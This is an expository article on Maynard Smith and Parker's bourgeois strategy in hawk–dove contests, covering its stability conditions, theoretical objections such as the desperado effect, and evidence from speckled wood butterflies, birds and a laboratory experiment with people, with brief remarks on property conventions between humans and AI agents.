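# Maynard Smith's bourgeois strategy and property conventions between humans and AIs

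## The hawk–dove–bourgeois game and its main result

The bourgeois strategy is to fight for a resource you already hold and give way when someone else holds it. It comes from evolutionary game theory, which treats inherited behaviours as strategies and measures their success by the number of offspring they produce. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Geoffrey Parker worked out its logic in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976). They found that a population can settle disputes by possession alone, without fighting, even when possession has nothing to do with strength or need. Economists and philosophers have since used similar reasoning to explain how property could arise among people without a government to enforce it. The strategy also bears on whether shared ownership rules could keep humans and AI agents (AI systems that act in the world with little supervision) from fighting over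 resources.

### Why animals hold back

Red deer stags carry antlers that can do serious damage, yet many of their disputes end after roaring, walking side by side and perhaps a pushing match. For much of the twentieth century, biologists explained this restraint as being for the good of the species. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, quotes Julian Huxley's claim that using dangerous weapons "would militate against the survival of the species". That explanation is weak because natural selection works mostly on individuals. If restraint helps the species but puts the animal that shows it at a disadvantage, less restrained animals will leave more offspring and the restraint will disappear.

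In 1973 Maynard Smith and George Price proposed an explanation that needed only individual advantage. They ran a computer simulation and concluded that an animal does best to display harmlessly and to escalate only against an opponent that escalates. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, point out that the simulation had five strategies, including "mouse", "bully" and "retaliator". The textbook hawk–dove game is a later, one-move simplification, according to Grodwohl and Parker (2023), in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*.

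That left unexplained how two evenly matched animals ever finish a contest. Maynard Smith wrote in 1974 that rational beings would agree to toss a coin, and the loser would leave at once. Animals cannot make such an agreement, but arrival order could replace the coin, with latecomers always retreating. A latecomer with an equal chance of winning seems to have no reason to retreat, yet he showed that this arrangement can be stable in contests of pure endurance, where the animal that displays longer wins.

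Parker came to the subject through dung flies. Maynard Smith (1989) recalled in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* that he learned after the 1973 paper that the flies in Parker's doctoral research already behaved as the theory predicted, and he contacted Parker. Parker had also been arguing that most real contestants are unequal. Their joint paper analysed contests in which the two sides differed in some way, including contests that could end in injury.

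### Evolutionarily stable strategies

In this theory, a strategy specifies what an animal does in every situation it may face. If contests have an owner and an intruder, the strategy covers both roles. Animals inherit their strategies rather than reasoning their way to them. The payoff of a contest is the resulting change in an animal's expected number of offspring.

The theory looks for an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: one that, when nearly every member of a population follows it, no rare alternative can beat. Write E(I, J) for the expected payoff to an animal that plays I against an opponent that plays J. Maynard Smith and Parker count I as an ESS if, for every alternative J, either

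- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

In a population playing I, a rare mutant playing J meets I almost every time. If J earns less against I than I earns against itself, the mutant dies out. If they earn exactly the same, the outcome depends on the few meetings with other mutants, and I survives only if it earns more against J than J earns against itself. This tie-break makes an ESS more demanding than a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, which requires only that nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. A strategy is always stable relative to a list of alternatives, so it can stop being an ESS when a new alternative is considered.

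### Hawks and doves

Two animals want a resource worth V. A hawk escalates and keeps fighting until its opponent retreats or one of them gets hurt. A dove displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. Losing a fight reduces an animal's payoff by C. The table gives the payoff to the animal using the strategy on the left.

| | Against hawk | Against dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
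| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

Two hawks each have an even chance of gaining V or losing C. A hawk that meets a dove gains V, and the dove leaves unhurt with nothing. Two doves settle the contest by display, and each wins half the time.

When V is greater than C, hawk does better than dove whatever the opponent does, so everyone plays hawk. When C is greater than V, neither pure strategy is stable. A hawk can invade a population of doves because it gets V from each contest, while the doves get V/2. A dove can invade a population of hawks because it gets at least zero, while hawks fighting each other get a negative payoff on average.

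A mixture does. Suppose animals play hawk with probability P. For the mixture to hold, hawk and dove must earn the same against it:

P(V − C)/2 + (1 − P)V = (1 − P)V/2

This reduces to V − PC = 0, so P = V/C. Every alternative gets the same payoff against this mixture, so its stability depends on the tie-break. Against a mutant that plays hawk with some other probability P′, the mixture does better than the mutant does against itself by C(P − P′)²/2, which is always positive. The population can reach this balance if each animal varies its behaviour from contest to contest, or if a fraction V/C are lifelong hawks and the rest are lifelong doves.

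Take V = 2 and C = 4. Animals play hawk half the time, so a quarter of contests pit hawk against hawk. The loser's payoff in each of those fights is −4, so the average loss is 1 per contest out of the 2 units at stake. The two contestants divide the remaining 1, for an average payoff of 0.5 each. The mixture is stable, even though the losses from fighting equal half the value of the resource.

### Adding an owner and an intruder

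Now suppose that one contestant in each pair is the owner, which arrived first, and the other is the intruder. Both know their roles. Ownership changes neither the value of the resource nor the chance of winning a fight, and over many contests each animal is the owner half the time. The bourgeois strategy is to play hawk as owner and dove as intruder. The full matrix below gives each formula and its value for V = 2 and C = 4.

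| | Against hawk | Against dove | Against bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 = −1 | V = 2 | (3V − C)/4 = 0.5 |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 = 1 | V/4 = 0.5 |
| **Bourgeois** | (V − C)/4 = −0.5 | 3V/4 = 1.5 | V/2 = 1 |

Each new entry is an average over the two roles, owner and intruder. A hawk that meets a bourgeois animal fights an owner half the time, with an average payoff of (V − C)/2, and chases off an intruder the other half, gaining V. Two bourgeois animals never fight or waste time on a standoff, because one is always the owner and the other always leaves, so each gets V half the time.

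The last column, which lists payoffs against bourgeois, shows whether bourgeois is stable. Bourgeois earns V/2 against itself. A dove earns V/4, which is always less, and a hawk earns (3V − C)/4, which is less than V/2 exactly when C exceeds V. In the example, a bourgeois animal in a bourgeois population earns 1, while a stray hawk or dove earns 0.5.

Checking each role shows that the same conclusion holds for any rule that takes account of the roles. An owner facing an intruder that will retreat gets V by playing hawk and only V/2 by playing dove. An intruder facing an owner that will fight gets (V − C)/2 by playing hawk, which is below zero when C exceeds V, and zero by leaving. Following the rule is therefore the better choice in both roles. This also explains why a latecomer with an even chance of winning retreats. The owner will fight, and an even chance of gaining V is outweighed by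 an even chance of losing the larger amount C.

The mixture of hawks and doves is no longer stable once animals can tell owner from intruder. In the example, a bourgeois mutant earns 0.5 against the mixture, the same as everyone else. But against another bourgeois it earns 1, while the mixture earns only 0.5, so the mutants gain an advantage as soon as they start to meet one another. The opposite rule, anti-bourgeois, under which owners retreat and intruders fight, earns the same payoffs in each of these cases.

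Bourgeois still does best against itself if doves incur a penalty for displaying, which they do not in the simple matrix. On a College of the Holy Cross teaching page that includes this penalty, two doves average 15 each over a resource worth 50, instead of the 25 they would get without it. Against a bourgeois opponent, bourgeois still earns 25, compared with 12.5 for a hawk and 7.5 for a dove. The equal split of roles matters more. Maynard Smith and Parker assumed that the genes behind an animal's strategy are independent of whatever makes it an owner or an intruder, so a loser today may well be an owner tomorrow. An animal that is always the intruder gets nothing from playing bourgeois, and the biologist Alan Grafen later based an objection on this point, known as the desperado effect.

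The 1976 paper doesn't use the word "bourgeois". It gives the rule as "escalate if A, retreat if B", where A and B stand for roles such as discoverer and latecomer. The name is in *Asymmetric games*, the chapter on ownership in Maynard Smith's book *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (1982), where he gives the rule as "If owner, Hawk; if intruder, Dove". The name may have appeared in print earlier. The bibliography in Sigmund's *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2005) lists several other pieces by Maynard Smith from the years between, including a 1976 *American Scientist* essay with the same title as the book.

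### Why study a difference that makes no difference

Maynard Smith and Parker sorted the differences between contestants into three kinds. One side may have more to gain from winning, one side may be the better fighter, or the two may differ in a way that affects neither of these, which they called an uncorrelated asymmetry. They admitted that they could give no example of an uncorrelated asymmetry, because any real difference probably has some small effect on the gain from winning or on fighting ability.

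They analysed it anyway to answer a possible objection. Suppose a field biologist finds that owners nearly always win, although they are hardly stronger than intruders and value the territory hardly more. A critic could object that such slight advantages cannot explain such a lopsided result. The objection fails if a difference that affects neither strength nor the value of the territory can settle contests, because the slight advantages then need not explain the result. The authors stated that they were not denying these advantages, only claiming that contests can end peacefully without them.

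This result shows only that ownership alone could settle a contest, and Maynard Smith sometimes claimed more than that. Looking back in 1989, he wrote that when an owner does value the resource more, the fact is "usually irrelevant", because ownership would have settled the contest without it. But when owners also value the resource more, both explanations predict that the owner will win, and only experiments that separate them can show which is right. Researchers have tried this since the 1970s, most famously with the speckled wood butterfly, and Leimar and McNamara now think that owners usually win because they fight better or value the resource more.

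### When one side is stronger

Maynard Smith and Parker also considered the case where the difference does affect who wins. They let the stronger contestant win a fight with probability x, where x is above one half, and supposed that both animals know which of them is stronger. The animals could then avoid fighting by following either the "common-sense" rule that the weaker one retreats or the "paradoxical" rule that the stronger one does.

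Consider a population that follows the paradoxical rule. A strong animal that obeys gets zero. If it breaks the rule and fights, it wins V with probability x and loses C with probability 1 − x, for an expected payoff of xV − (1 − x)C. Obedience is the better choice only if that figure is negative, which means

C/V > x/(1 − x)

The right-hand side is the odds that the stronger side wins. By the same reasoning, applied to the weaker animal, the common-sense rule is stable when C/V exceeds (1 − x)/x. Below that level, injury is so minor relative to the prize that both sides always fight.

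| Stronger side's chance of winning (x) | Weaker side yields: stable if C/V exceeds | Stronger side yields: stable if C/V exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 |

Suppose the harm from losing a fight is ten times the value of the resource. A paradoxical rule, which favours the weaker side, can then deter an opponent that would win nine fights in ten, but not one that would win 99 in 100. As the stronger side's chance of winning, x, approaches 1, the ratio of harm to value needed to sustain the rule rises without limit. If the stronger side never loses, no threat of injury is enough. The same threshold applies to an ownership rule whenever the intruder is known to be stronger, because a strong intruder that respects a weak owner is following the paradoxical rule.

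Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that paradoxical rules occur in nature, though they did not rule them out. Wherever one is stable, the common-sense rule is stable too, and it is easier to reach. They showed this for contests in which one side has more to gain. In a population that ignores the difference, a mutant that persists when it has more to gain can spread, but one that persists when it has less to gain cannot. Mistakes also affect which rules are stable. In one version of the model, animals misjudged their relative size a third of the time. When the larger animal always won, no paradoxical rule was stable at any value of C/V. When size was a less reliable guide to the winner, a paradoxical rule became stable again for values of C/V between 2.3 and 18.

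*Avoiding the bullies* (2021) models a population whose members have ranks and meet at random, with the higher-ranked one doing better in a fight. The convention survives as long as the higher-ranked individual gets a lower payoff from fighting than from yielding to a hawk, which is a more general form of the 1976 condition. Once fighting gives the top-ranked individuals the higher payoff, they stop following the convention, and it eventually collapses for the whole population, including pairs that had been following it.

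### Conventions and focal points

A rule like bourgeois is a convention: each party does best to follow it as long as the others do, although another rule could have served. Driving on the right is the usual example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) traces the modern analysis to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1969 described conventions as arbitrary solutions to recurring coordination problems that keep themselves going. His definition does not quite fit property. A driver on the right wants everyone else on the right too, whereas a bourgeois owner would be happier if its rivals were doves all the time, including when they are the owners. The economist Robert Sugden therefore argued for a broader definition without the requirement that everyone prefer general conformity, and "convention" has that broader sense here. (The encyclopedia illustrates his point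 with payoffs that give two fighting hawks ½ each over a prize of 2. That implies C = 1, and at so low a cost everyone should fight, so the example needs a larger C to work.)

The economist Thomas Schelling argued that when several conventions would work, people can settle on the same one by choosing a focal point, a solution they expect one another to pick because it stands out. He asked people where and when they would meet a friend in New York on a given day if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station at noon, although meeting there and then had no higher payoff than meeting at another place or time.

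David Hume had applied much the same idea to property more than two centuries before. He thought people form a convention to leave one another in possession of their goods because each sees that doing so is in his interest, provided the others do the same. Deciding who gets what is harder. In *Of the rules, which determine property*, Hume considers giving each thing to the person it suits best. He rejects the idea because several people may have equally good claims and all of them will judge their own case with partiality, so the rule would start the quarrels it was meant to end. Instead, he says, people founding a society let everyone keep what he already has, and afterwards they mostly give new things to whoever takes them first. Hume suspected that imagination fixes these rules more than public benefit does, and wrote that first possession "always engages the attention most".

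Hume also saw that it can be unclear who possesses something. In his example, two Greek colonies each sent a messenger to claim a deserted city. The slower runner, seeing that he would lose the race, threw his spear into the gate before his rival arrived. Hume thought the dispute impossible to decide, because the idea of possession doesn't settle whether a spear counts. The bourgeois model excludes this problem by assuming that both contestants know their roles for certain. If both sincerely believed they were the owner, both would fight under the bourgeois rule.

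Sugden combined Hume's account with Maynard Smith's in the 1980s. He argued that people who repeatedly face hawk–dove contests could learn an ownership rule by trial and error, without anyone having to design or enforce it. His example in *Spontaneous Order* (1989) is a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast with an unwritten rule that, after a storm, the first person onto a stretch of shore after high tide had the right to gather the driftwood there.

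Philosophers still disagree about how much of this depends on salience, a shared sense of what stands out. Brian Skyrms has argued that evolution can select a convention without it, by chance, depending on where the population starts. Sugden replies that learners still need salience, because any run of past contests fits many rules, and two people will learn the same one only if they already tend to generalise in the same way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts his point, learning a convention is itself a coordination problem.

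## Theoretical objections to the bourgeois result

The bourgeois result comes from a simple game with fixed payoffs, in which strangers meet once and both know who the owner is. Biologists and philosophers have changed each of these assumptions, and in some of the resulting models respect for ownership does not persist.

### The opposite rule is just as stable

Anti-bourgeois prevents fights as well as bourgeois does and is stable under the same condition, that C exceeds V. The basic model therefore explains why animals might settle disputes by ownership, but not why owners would win.

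With V = 2 and C = 4 again, bourgeois and anti-bourgeois animals do worse against each other than animals with no convention do. When the bourgeois animal is the owner, both play hawk and average −1. When it is the intruder, both play dove and average 1. Each therefore averages 0 over the two roles, compared with 1 if they shared either rule and 0.5 in the mixture of hawks and doves. If the two groups mix at random, the more common rule spreads. In a population that is 60% bourgeois, for example, bourgeois animals average 0.6 and the others 0.4.

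Maynard Smith replied in his 1982 book that anti-bourgeois leads to an "infinite regress". An owner that gives up its territory becomes an intruder, takes over another's, and soon has to give that up too, so no animal stays in one place long enough to breed. The social spider *Oecobius civitas* comes close to this. According to Yee (2018), in *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games*, a spider that has lost its web may dart into a neighbour's, and the neighbour then darts into another, so one disturbance can set off a chain of moves. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, knew of only one other species in which intruders systematically displace owners, the goldeye fish in captivity.

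The regress remained a verbal argument until Mike Mesterton-Gibbons and Thomas Sherratt modelled it in 2014. In their game, the same two animals have a fixed probability of meeting again, and an animal loses fitness both when it takes over a site and when it gives one up. They found that bourgeois is the only stable convention if the chance of meeting again and the fitness lost by fighting are both high enough, with thresholds that depend on the fitness lost by changing places. Otherwise anti-bourgeois can persist, although it wastes everyone's effort, because an owner that refuses to leave must fight an intruder that expects to take over, and one such fight may reduce its fitness more than many moves would.

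Work on networks makes the puzzle harder. In *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks*, Foley, Forber and colleagues (2018) simulated agents that each visit another agent every round and play a hawk–dove game with it. The agents learn by reinforcement, repeating choices more often the higher the payoffs those choices have brought. They learn separately how to behave as host, how to behave as visitor and whom to visit. When agents visited hosts at random and both roles had the same payoffs, bourgeois and anti-bourgeois emerged equally often. When agents could learn whom to visit, anti-bourgeois was by far the most common result, and it remained common even when the payoffs moderately favoured bourgeois.

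The bias arises because only visitors choose whom they interact with. Suppose one agent happens to play dove at home. Others learn to visit it and play hawk, and the host, which earns a little from each visit, learns to keep giving way. When it visits another agent that gives way at home, it learns to play hawk as a visitor too. It now follows the full anti-bourgeois rule, which the rest of the population soon learns.

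Foley and colleagues call this a host–guest norm and note that such norms are common among people. But the hosts in their account either keep their homes after giving way or can find new ones without serious loss, which is closer to a guest taking the best chair than to a stranger taking the house. *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022) argues from these models that ownership rarely evolves when little is at stake, which is when it would be a true convention. Ownership does prevail when a lot is at stake, but because holding the resource is valuable in itself. The article argues that a conventional ownership norm could still have had a non-conventional origin. This leaves room for the bourgeois rule but weakens the claim that avoiding fights made ownership common.

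### The desperado effect

Bourgeois is stable only if C exceeds V, and the basic model treats both as fixed. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, accepted the algebra but argued that V and C depend on the convention. Where animals respect ownership, the winner of a territory will probably keep it for a long time, so V is high. C is how much worse off an animal is if it fights and loses than if it retreats, so C is low for an intruder that has little to gain from retreating.

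Three conditions together produce this situation:

- **Territories last.** Today's owner will still be there tomorrow, so an intruder cannot count on its turn coming round.
- **Reproduction requires a territory.** An animal without one leaves no offspring while it waits.
- **Vacancies are rare.** Waiting will probably never end in ownership.

Under these conditions, even an intruder certain to die in a fight loses only its small chance of finding a vacancy. C falls to zero as vacancies disappear, so it can no longer exceed V.

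Grafen gives no figures, but the following example uses his definitions. Suppose an owner can expect ten more offspring, and an intruder that always retreats can expect one. Winning a territory then gains the intruder nine (V = 9), while dying in a fight loses it one (C = 1). An even fight to the death gives it five offspring on average, so it should fight. If vacancies were common enough for such an intruder to expect six, V would be 4 and C would be 6, and it should retreat. Respect for ownership therefore requires waiting for a vacancy to be worth more than half as much as owning if losers always die, and still more if some survive.

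Being stronger does not necessarily protect the owner either. In the first example, an intruder gains by fighting if its chance of winning is above one in ten. The common-sense rule that weaker animals retreat therefore fails too. Like the ownership rule, it works only if losing is harmful enough.

Grafen named this the desperado effect and extended it to what he called divisive asymmetries. A difference between contestants is divisive if respecting it means that some individuals will always lose from some point in their lives onward. Adult size is an example, because the smallest adult stays the smallest. Age is divisive if the rule favours the young, because the old will lose for the rest of their lives, but not if it favours the old, because the young will benefit later if they avoid injury now.

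The argument does not rule out bourgeois where single contests matter little. Speckled wood butterflies hold patches of sunlight on the forest floor, but a patch may vanish and new ones appear within two hours, and some mating probably happens elsewhere. All three conditions fail, so Grafen accepted that bourgeois could be stable there. He expected real fights over long-term territories, even if observers rarely see them. An intruder looking for a vacancy has to provoke owners into showing themselves and then leave, and one that intends to fight may test several owners before attacking the weakest. In both cases, observers would see many retreats that look like respect for ownership.

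Yee's Hawk–Dove–Possessor game, a model of human property, seems to give the opposite answer. "Possessor" is bourgeois under another name, except that a player is the owner in a fraction f of its encounters instead of half. When land is scarce, f is small: with one plot for every hundred people, it is about 1%. In a population of possessors, the three strategies earn:

- possessor: fV
- hawk: fV + (1 − f)(V − C)/2
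- dove: fV/2

(Yee writes h for the expected cost to each fighter, which is C/2 here.) Hawk does worse than possessor whenever C exceeds V, and dove does worse than possessor whenever f, the chance of ownership, is above zero.

The two models differ because Yee keeps C fixed, so losing a fight hurts a player with almost no prospect of land as much as anyone else. His game also assigns roles by chance, so nobody is permanently landless. But with C fixed and above V, even a player that never owned anything would lose by attacking owners, whereas in Grafen's account that player has nothing to lose.

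The right assumption depends on what the parties have outside the contest. A landless person usually has a livelihood and a family that a fight would put at risk, whereas an animal that can breed only on a territory has, in evolutionary terms, nothing else. The same question would apply to AI systems that could never own anything.

Yee also lets players trade. If an intruder values a plot more than its owner does, the two can agree on a price that leaves both better off. Traders do better than players who merely respect possession, and for some costs of fighting, trading is stable even though respecting possession alone is not. Trade gives some players who would otherwise fight a peaceful alternative, but only if they have something to pay with.

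### When fighting changes the odds

Grafen showed that a convention changes what intruders have to lose. Fighting changes it too, because dead rivals no longer compete for vacancies. Kokko and colleagues built a model that includes this feedback. They also pointed out that an owner about to lose its only chance to breed has as much reason to fight as a desperate intruder. Desperation alone therefore cannot explain why owners and intruders behave differently.

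The model's population consists of territory owners, which breed, and "floaters", which have no territory and don't breed. Floaters come across occupied territories at a fixed rate, and the nearest floater takes over when an owner dies. If only one side is willing to fight, it gets the territory. If both are willing, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser may die. The value of each choice depends on the number of floaters, the death rates and the supply of vacancies, rather than on a fixed V and C. All three depend in turn on how much the animals fight.

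In one of their cases, a floater inspects ten territories in the time an owner takes to produce one offspring, and half of all losers die. The equations give one floater per territory if intruders always retreat, but one for every eleven territories if everyone fights. A floater in the violent population finds vacancies 16 times as fast, so waiting becomes better the more other floaters fight. Owners, by contrast, have more reason to defend their territories when there are fewer floaters, because fewer challenges make a territory worth more.

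The model has four possible equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Owners | Intruders | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete respect | Fight | Retreat | Owners often die of other causes; fights are dangerous |
| Partial respect | Fight | Sometimes challenge | Challenges become rarer as fights get deadlier, owners die sooner or floaters find territories faster |
| No respect | Fight | Fight | Floaters die young and find few territories; owners live long; fights are fairly safe |
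| Anti-bourgeois | Retreat | Fight | Owners die often and floaters rarely; floaters find many territories; fights are dangerous |

A population in which nobody fights is never stable. The anti-bourgeois strategy remains stable wherever complete or partial respect for ownership is, so the feedback does not eliminate it. But a stable equilibrium matters only if a population can reach it, so Kokko and colleagues started with a population in which everyone fights, which they considered the most plausible ancestral state, and followed its evolution under 1,000 random sets of conditions. It reached complete or partial respect in 592 cases, stayed at no respect in 398 and became anti-bourgeois in 10. In those 10 cases, owners' death rate from causes other than fighting averaged 44 times that of floaters, which is very unlikely in nature.

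This answers the first objection well and Grafen's partly. Respect for owners can evolve even when owners and intruders are equally strong, and the anti-bourgeois strategy hardly ever does. Earlier models reached that result only by building in some advantage for owners. Partial respect also answers Grafen's question of why intruders would approach owners at all if they always retreat.

But desperados survive in the model's 398 cases of no respect, under much the same conditions he described. The proportions depend on how the random values were drawn, so they do not predict how common each outcome is among real species. Partial respect can also be weak. In one example, intruders still challenge 78% of the time. In another, differences in strength reduce challenges from about 40% of encounters to 23%, because strong animals accumulate as owners and floaters are more likely to be weak.

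### When both sides claim to be the owner

All these models assume that the contestants agree on who the owner is, but in nature an owner may be away when another animal arrives and settles in. Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014), in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, let intruders sometimes mistake themselves for owners. They found that this confusion can widen the conditions under which the bourgeois rule is stable. With repeated meetings, bourgeois could evolve even where it had previously needed owners to be better fighters.

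The basic game suggests that mistakes about ownership give owners more reason to break the anti-bourgeois rule. Under that rule, an intruder that thinks it is the owner gives way, so an owner that stands its ground sometimes keeps its territory without a fight. The authors concluded that confusion still does not fully explain why the rule is so rare.

Mistakes can help bourgeois displace its rival and still make life worse for the animals that follow it. A simple calculation, this reference's own, shows how much. Suppose that in a fraction m of contests both sides think they are the owner, and that otherwise they agree. Two bourgeois players then fight in a fraction m of their meetings, and each gets on average

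(1 − m)V/2 + m(V − C)/2 = V/2 − mC/2

The mixture of hawks and doves has an average payoff of V/2 − V²/(2C). The convention's payoff equals this when m = (V/C)², and at higher values of m its followers do worse than they would with no convention.

Players may keep following the convention even when m is above the break-even point. A player who feels sure of being the owner does better to fight if the opponent is unlikely enough to feel equally sure, which requires m to be below V/(2C − V). When C exceeds V, this limit is always higher than the break-even point.

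| C/V | Disagreement at which the convention's advantage is gone | Disagreement at which owners stop fighting reliably |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 14% |
| 10 | 1% | 5.3% |

Damaging fights deter intruders who know they are intruders, but they also make each honest disagreement about ownership more harmful. If the damage from losing a fight is ten times the value of the resource, disagreement in one contest out of a hundred cancels the benefit of the rule.

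Legal systems reduce such disagreement by tying possession to acts that others can see. Yee gives the example of *Pierson v. Post*, a New York case of 1805. Post was hunting a fox when another man killed it and carried it off. Post sued and lost, because the court held that a hunter must catch or mortally wound an animal to own it. If pursuit had counted as possession, two hunters chasing the same fox could both have claimed it in good faith.

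## Evidence from animals, people and language models

### Butterflies in patches of sunlight

The best-known evidence for the bourgeois strategy came from the zoologist Nick Davies's study of speckled wood butterflies. In the summer of 1976, Davies had just finished a doctorate on pied wagtails and was living in Wytham Woods, near Oxford, where he noticed male butterflies making short spiral flights in patches of sunlight. He wanted to find out whether the males were defending the patches, and butterflies were much easier to catch than wagtails. In an interview with Sridhar (2018), in *Revisiting Davies 1978*, he said that he did not know Maynard Smith and Parker's paper at the time.

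Davies marked several hundred butterflies and watched them for about five weeks. A male perched in a patch and waited for females. When another male came down from the treetops, the two spiralled for a few seconds and the intruder left. To check that intruders wanted the patches, Davies netted the owners. In every case a newcomer settled in the vacant patch and began to defend it.

He then released the original owner. From studying wagtails, he expected it to chase the newcomer off, but the newcomer won every time, even if it had held the patch for only a minute or two. The same butterfly had won as an owner, so a fixed difference in strength cannot explain why it lost as an intruder. Davies worried that time in the net had weakened the owners, so he released some of them onto empty patches. They quickly reoccupied the patches, but this didn't test whether they could still fight for one.

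Five times, Davies managed to put a second male into an occupied patch without the first one noticing. When the two males met, they fought much harder than usual, as the bourgeois rule predicts when both sides believe they are the owner. Davies forgot to record who won because he was so excited by the fights.

Wickman and Wiklund (1983), in *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly*, got a different result in Sweden. The contests they filmed averaged 50 and 85 seconds on the first two days and about 10 seconds after a week. They also saw 17 cases in which an owner left for a few minutes, a newcomer landed, and the owner won the patch back. On their own, those cases could fit a slightly different convention, under which a short absence does not end ownership. The long contests are harder to reconcile with any convention, because a contest should end once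 both males know their roles.

### Warmth, aggression and motivation

A rival explanation was that the warmer butterfly won. Basking warms a butterfly and may help it fly better, and a few minutes in a net might cool it enough to lose. Davies had not considered this at the time because the males in the treetops were in warm sunshine too.

Kemp and Wiklund (2004), in *Residency effects in animal contests*, tested both ideas in experiments on two physically different populations of speckled woods. They rejected both explanations, body temperature and residency as an arbitrary cue. Their results suggested that the more aggressive males end up as residents and that winning makes them more likely to win again. This explains why residents usually win, but it does not easily explain Davies's reversals, in which an established owner lost to a newcomer within minutes, unless the netting had affected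 the owner after all.

Other experiments suggest that residents have more to fight for. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) put virgin females in a large enclosure with a resident male, a non-resident male and one patch of sunlight. Residents mated about twice as often, mainly because males usually discovered females when the females flew through the sunlight. Leimar and McNamara describe another cage experiment in which males that had recently met females near a patch persisted longer in contests there. Such a male has reason to expect more females, so the patch is worth more to him than to a stranger.

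Krebs found something similar in birds. In *Territorial defence in the great tit (Parus major)*, he removed resident pairs, let replacements move in, and then released the original residents. The longer the replacements had been there, the more likely they were to win. Under a pure convention, the length of their stay should not matter as long as both sides agree that the replacements are now the owners. A gradual effect makes more sense if birds learn the territory and come to value it more. Fights were fiercest when the replacements had stayed for an intermediate time, when the two pairs' stakes may have been closest.

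The felt-tip marks may also have affected the results. Davies told Sridhar that he should have checked whether some colours did better than others. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* found that small artificial markings can affect who wins, with red-dotted males beating green-dotted ones more often than not. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* offers the unusual explanation that males chase a rival for longer if it looks attractive to them, so the red-dotted males "won" because their opponents found them less attractive and gave up sooner. If that is right, some of these contests were not really fights over territory.

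Davies now thinks he accepted the convention explanation too quickly. Vacancies were so common in that sunny summer that most males from the treetops eventually got a patch. He believes intruders left because a patch that would soon be free was not worth a serious fight. That explains why the contests were short, but not why the intruder was always the one to leave.

### Why field studies have not settled the question

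Kokko and colleagues reviewed the wider literature on animal contests and found that owners had an advantage in species ranging from sea urchins to mammals. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, cite the review as finding 84 species that follow the bourgeois convention. But Kokko and colleagues argue that most of the studies cannot show this, because the studies record who won a fight, while the theory is about who was willing to start one.

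If intruders always attack but owners are stronger and usually beat them, an observer would see owners winning even though nobody respects ownership. Kokko and colleagues think the speckled wood butterfly may be an example. In Kemp and Wiklund's experiments, contests always began at once, so intruders were not holding back.

Researchers can just as easily make the opposite error by studying only fights. If intruders respect ownership, most of them will leave without a fight, and such a study will miss them. One study of cichlid fish excluded every encounter in which the intruder simply retreated, which was 95% of the total. But an animal that flees may only have been passing through, so a retreat doesn't necessarily show respect for ownership.

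Most studies that compared fighting ability with residency found that fighting ability better predicted the winner. Residency had its strongest effects when the contestants were about the same size, when strong animals had accumulated as owners, or when holding the place helped in the fight, as holding a burrow does. Only contests between evenly matched animals offer much support for a convention, because strength does not decide them. The review therefore called the evidence inconclusive. Frequent wins by owners do not establish a convention, though one may still exist where owners are stronger or more motivated.

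### Possession in the laboratory

In experiments with people, researchers can make sure that ownership doesn't affect the payoffs. Fabbri and colleagues did this with 474 participants, mostly students, at a university in Rome. Each person joined a group of six and played 30 rounds of a hawk–dove game, each with a random partner from the group. The prize was 50 tokens, worth one euro. If both played hawk, each lost 25 tokens on average, and if both played dove, each got 15, because sharing had a small cost. The instructions called the moves "A" and "B" and never mentioned property.

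Before each game, the experimenters gave the two players different roles in one of five ways:

- **Labour:** both players moved sliders on a screen for a minute, and the one who placed more of them correctly got the 50 tokens.
- **Treasure trove:** the first player to find and enter a hidden code got the tokens.
- **Gift:** the computer gave the tokens to one player at random.
- **Earned colour:** the players had the same treasure hunt, but the winner got only a colour label, and nobody held the tokens.
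- **Random colour:** the computer labelled one player red and the other blue.

The player who started with the tokens could still lose them in the game. A pair coordinated if one player took the prize and the other gave way. Following any such rule would give each player 25 tokens per round on average, if the roles were shared equally. Without one, the equilibrium payoff is about 6. (The paper gives 7.5, but its own payoffs imply 6.25.)

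The next table converts the paper's regression results into odds, with labour as the baseline. A figure of 0.5 means a group had half the baseline odds of reaching a higher level of that kind of coordination.

| Treatment | Owner takes the prize, intruder yields | Intruder takes the prize, owner yields |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 1 | 1 |
| Treasure trove | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Earned colour | 0.89 | 1.03 |
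| Gift | 0.68 | 1.23 |
| Random colour | 0.53 | 5.5 |

Only the random-colour results differ clearly from those for labour, although the lower figure for gifts is borderline. The random-colour treatment had no natural owner, so the researchers treated whichever colour had won more often in a group's first ten rounds as the owner. This made it easier to find a convention, yet almost none of the groups settled on one. Where players possessed the tokens, the intruder sometimes took them in individual pairs, but anti-bourgeois never became the prevailing rule. The basic model predicts that it would about half the time.

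Earned possession worked best because owners who had worked for their tokens were more willing to fight, playing hawk more reliably than owners who got them by luck. Intruders gave way about equally often in both cases. Fabbri and colleagues connect the owners' greater willingness to fight with John Locke's theory that labour gives a person a claim to a thing, and with the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they have it.

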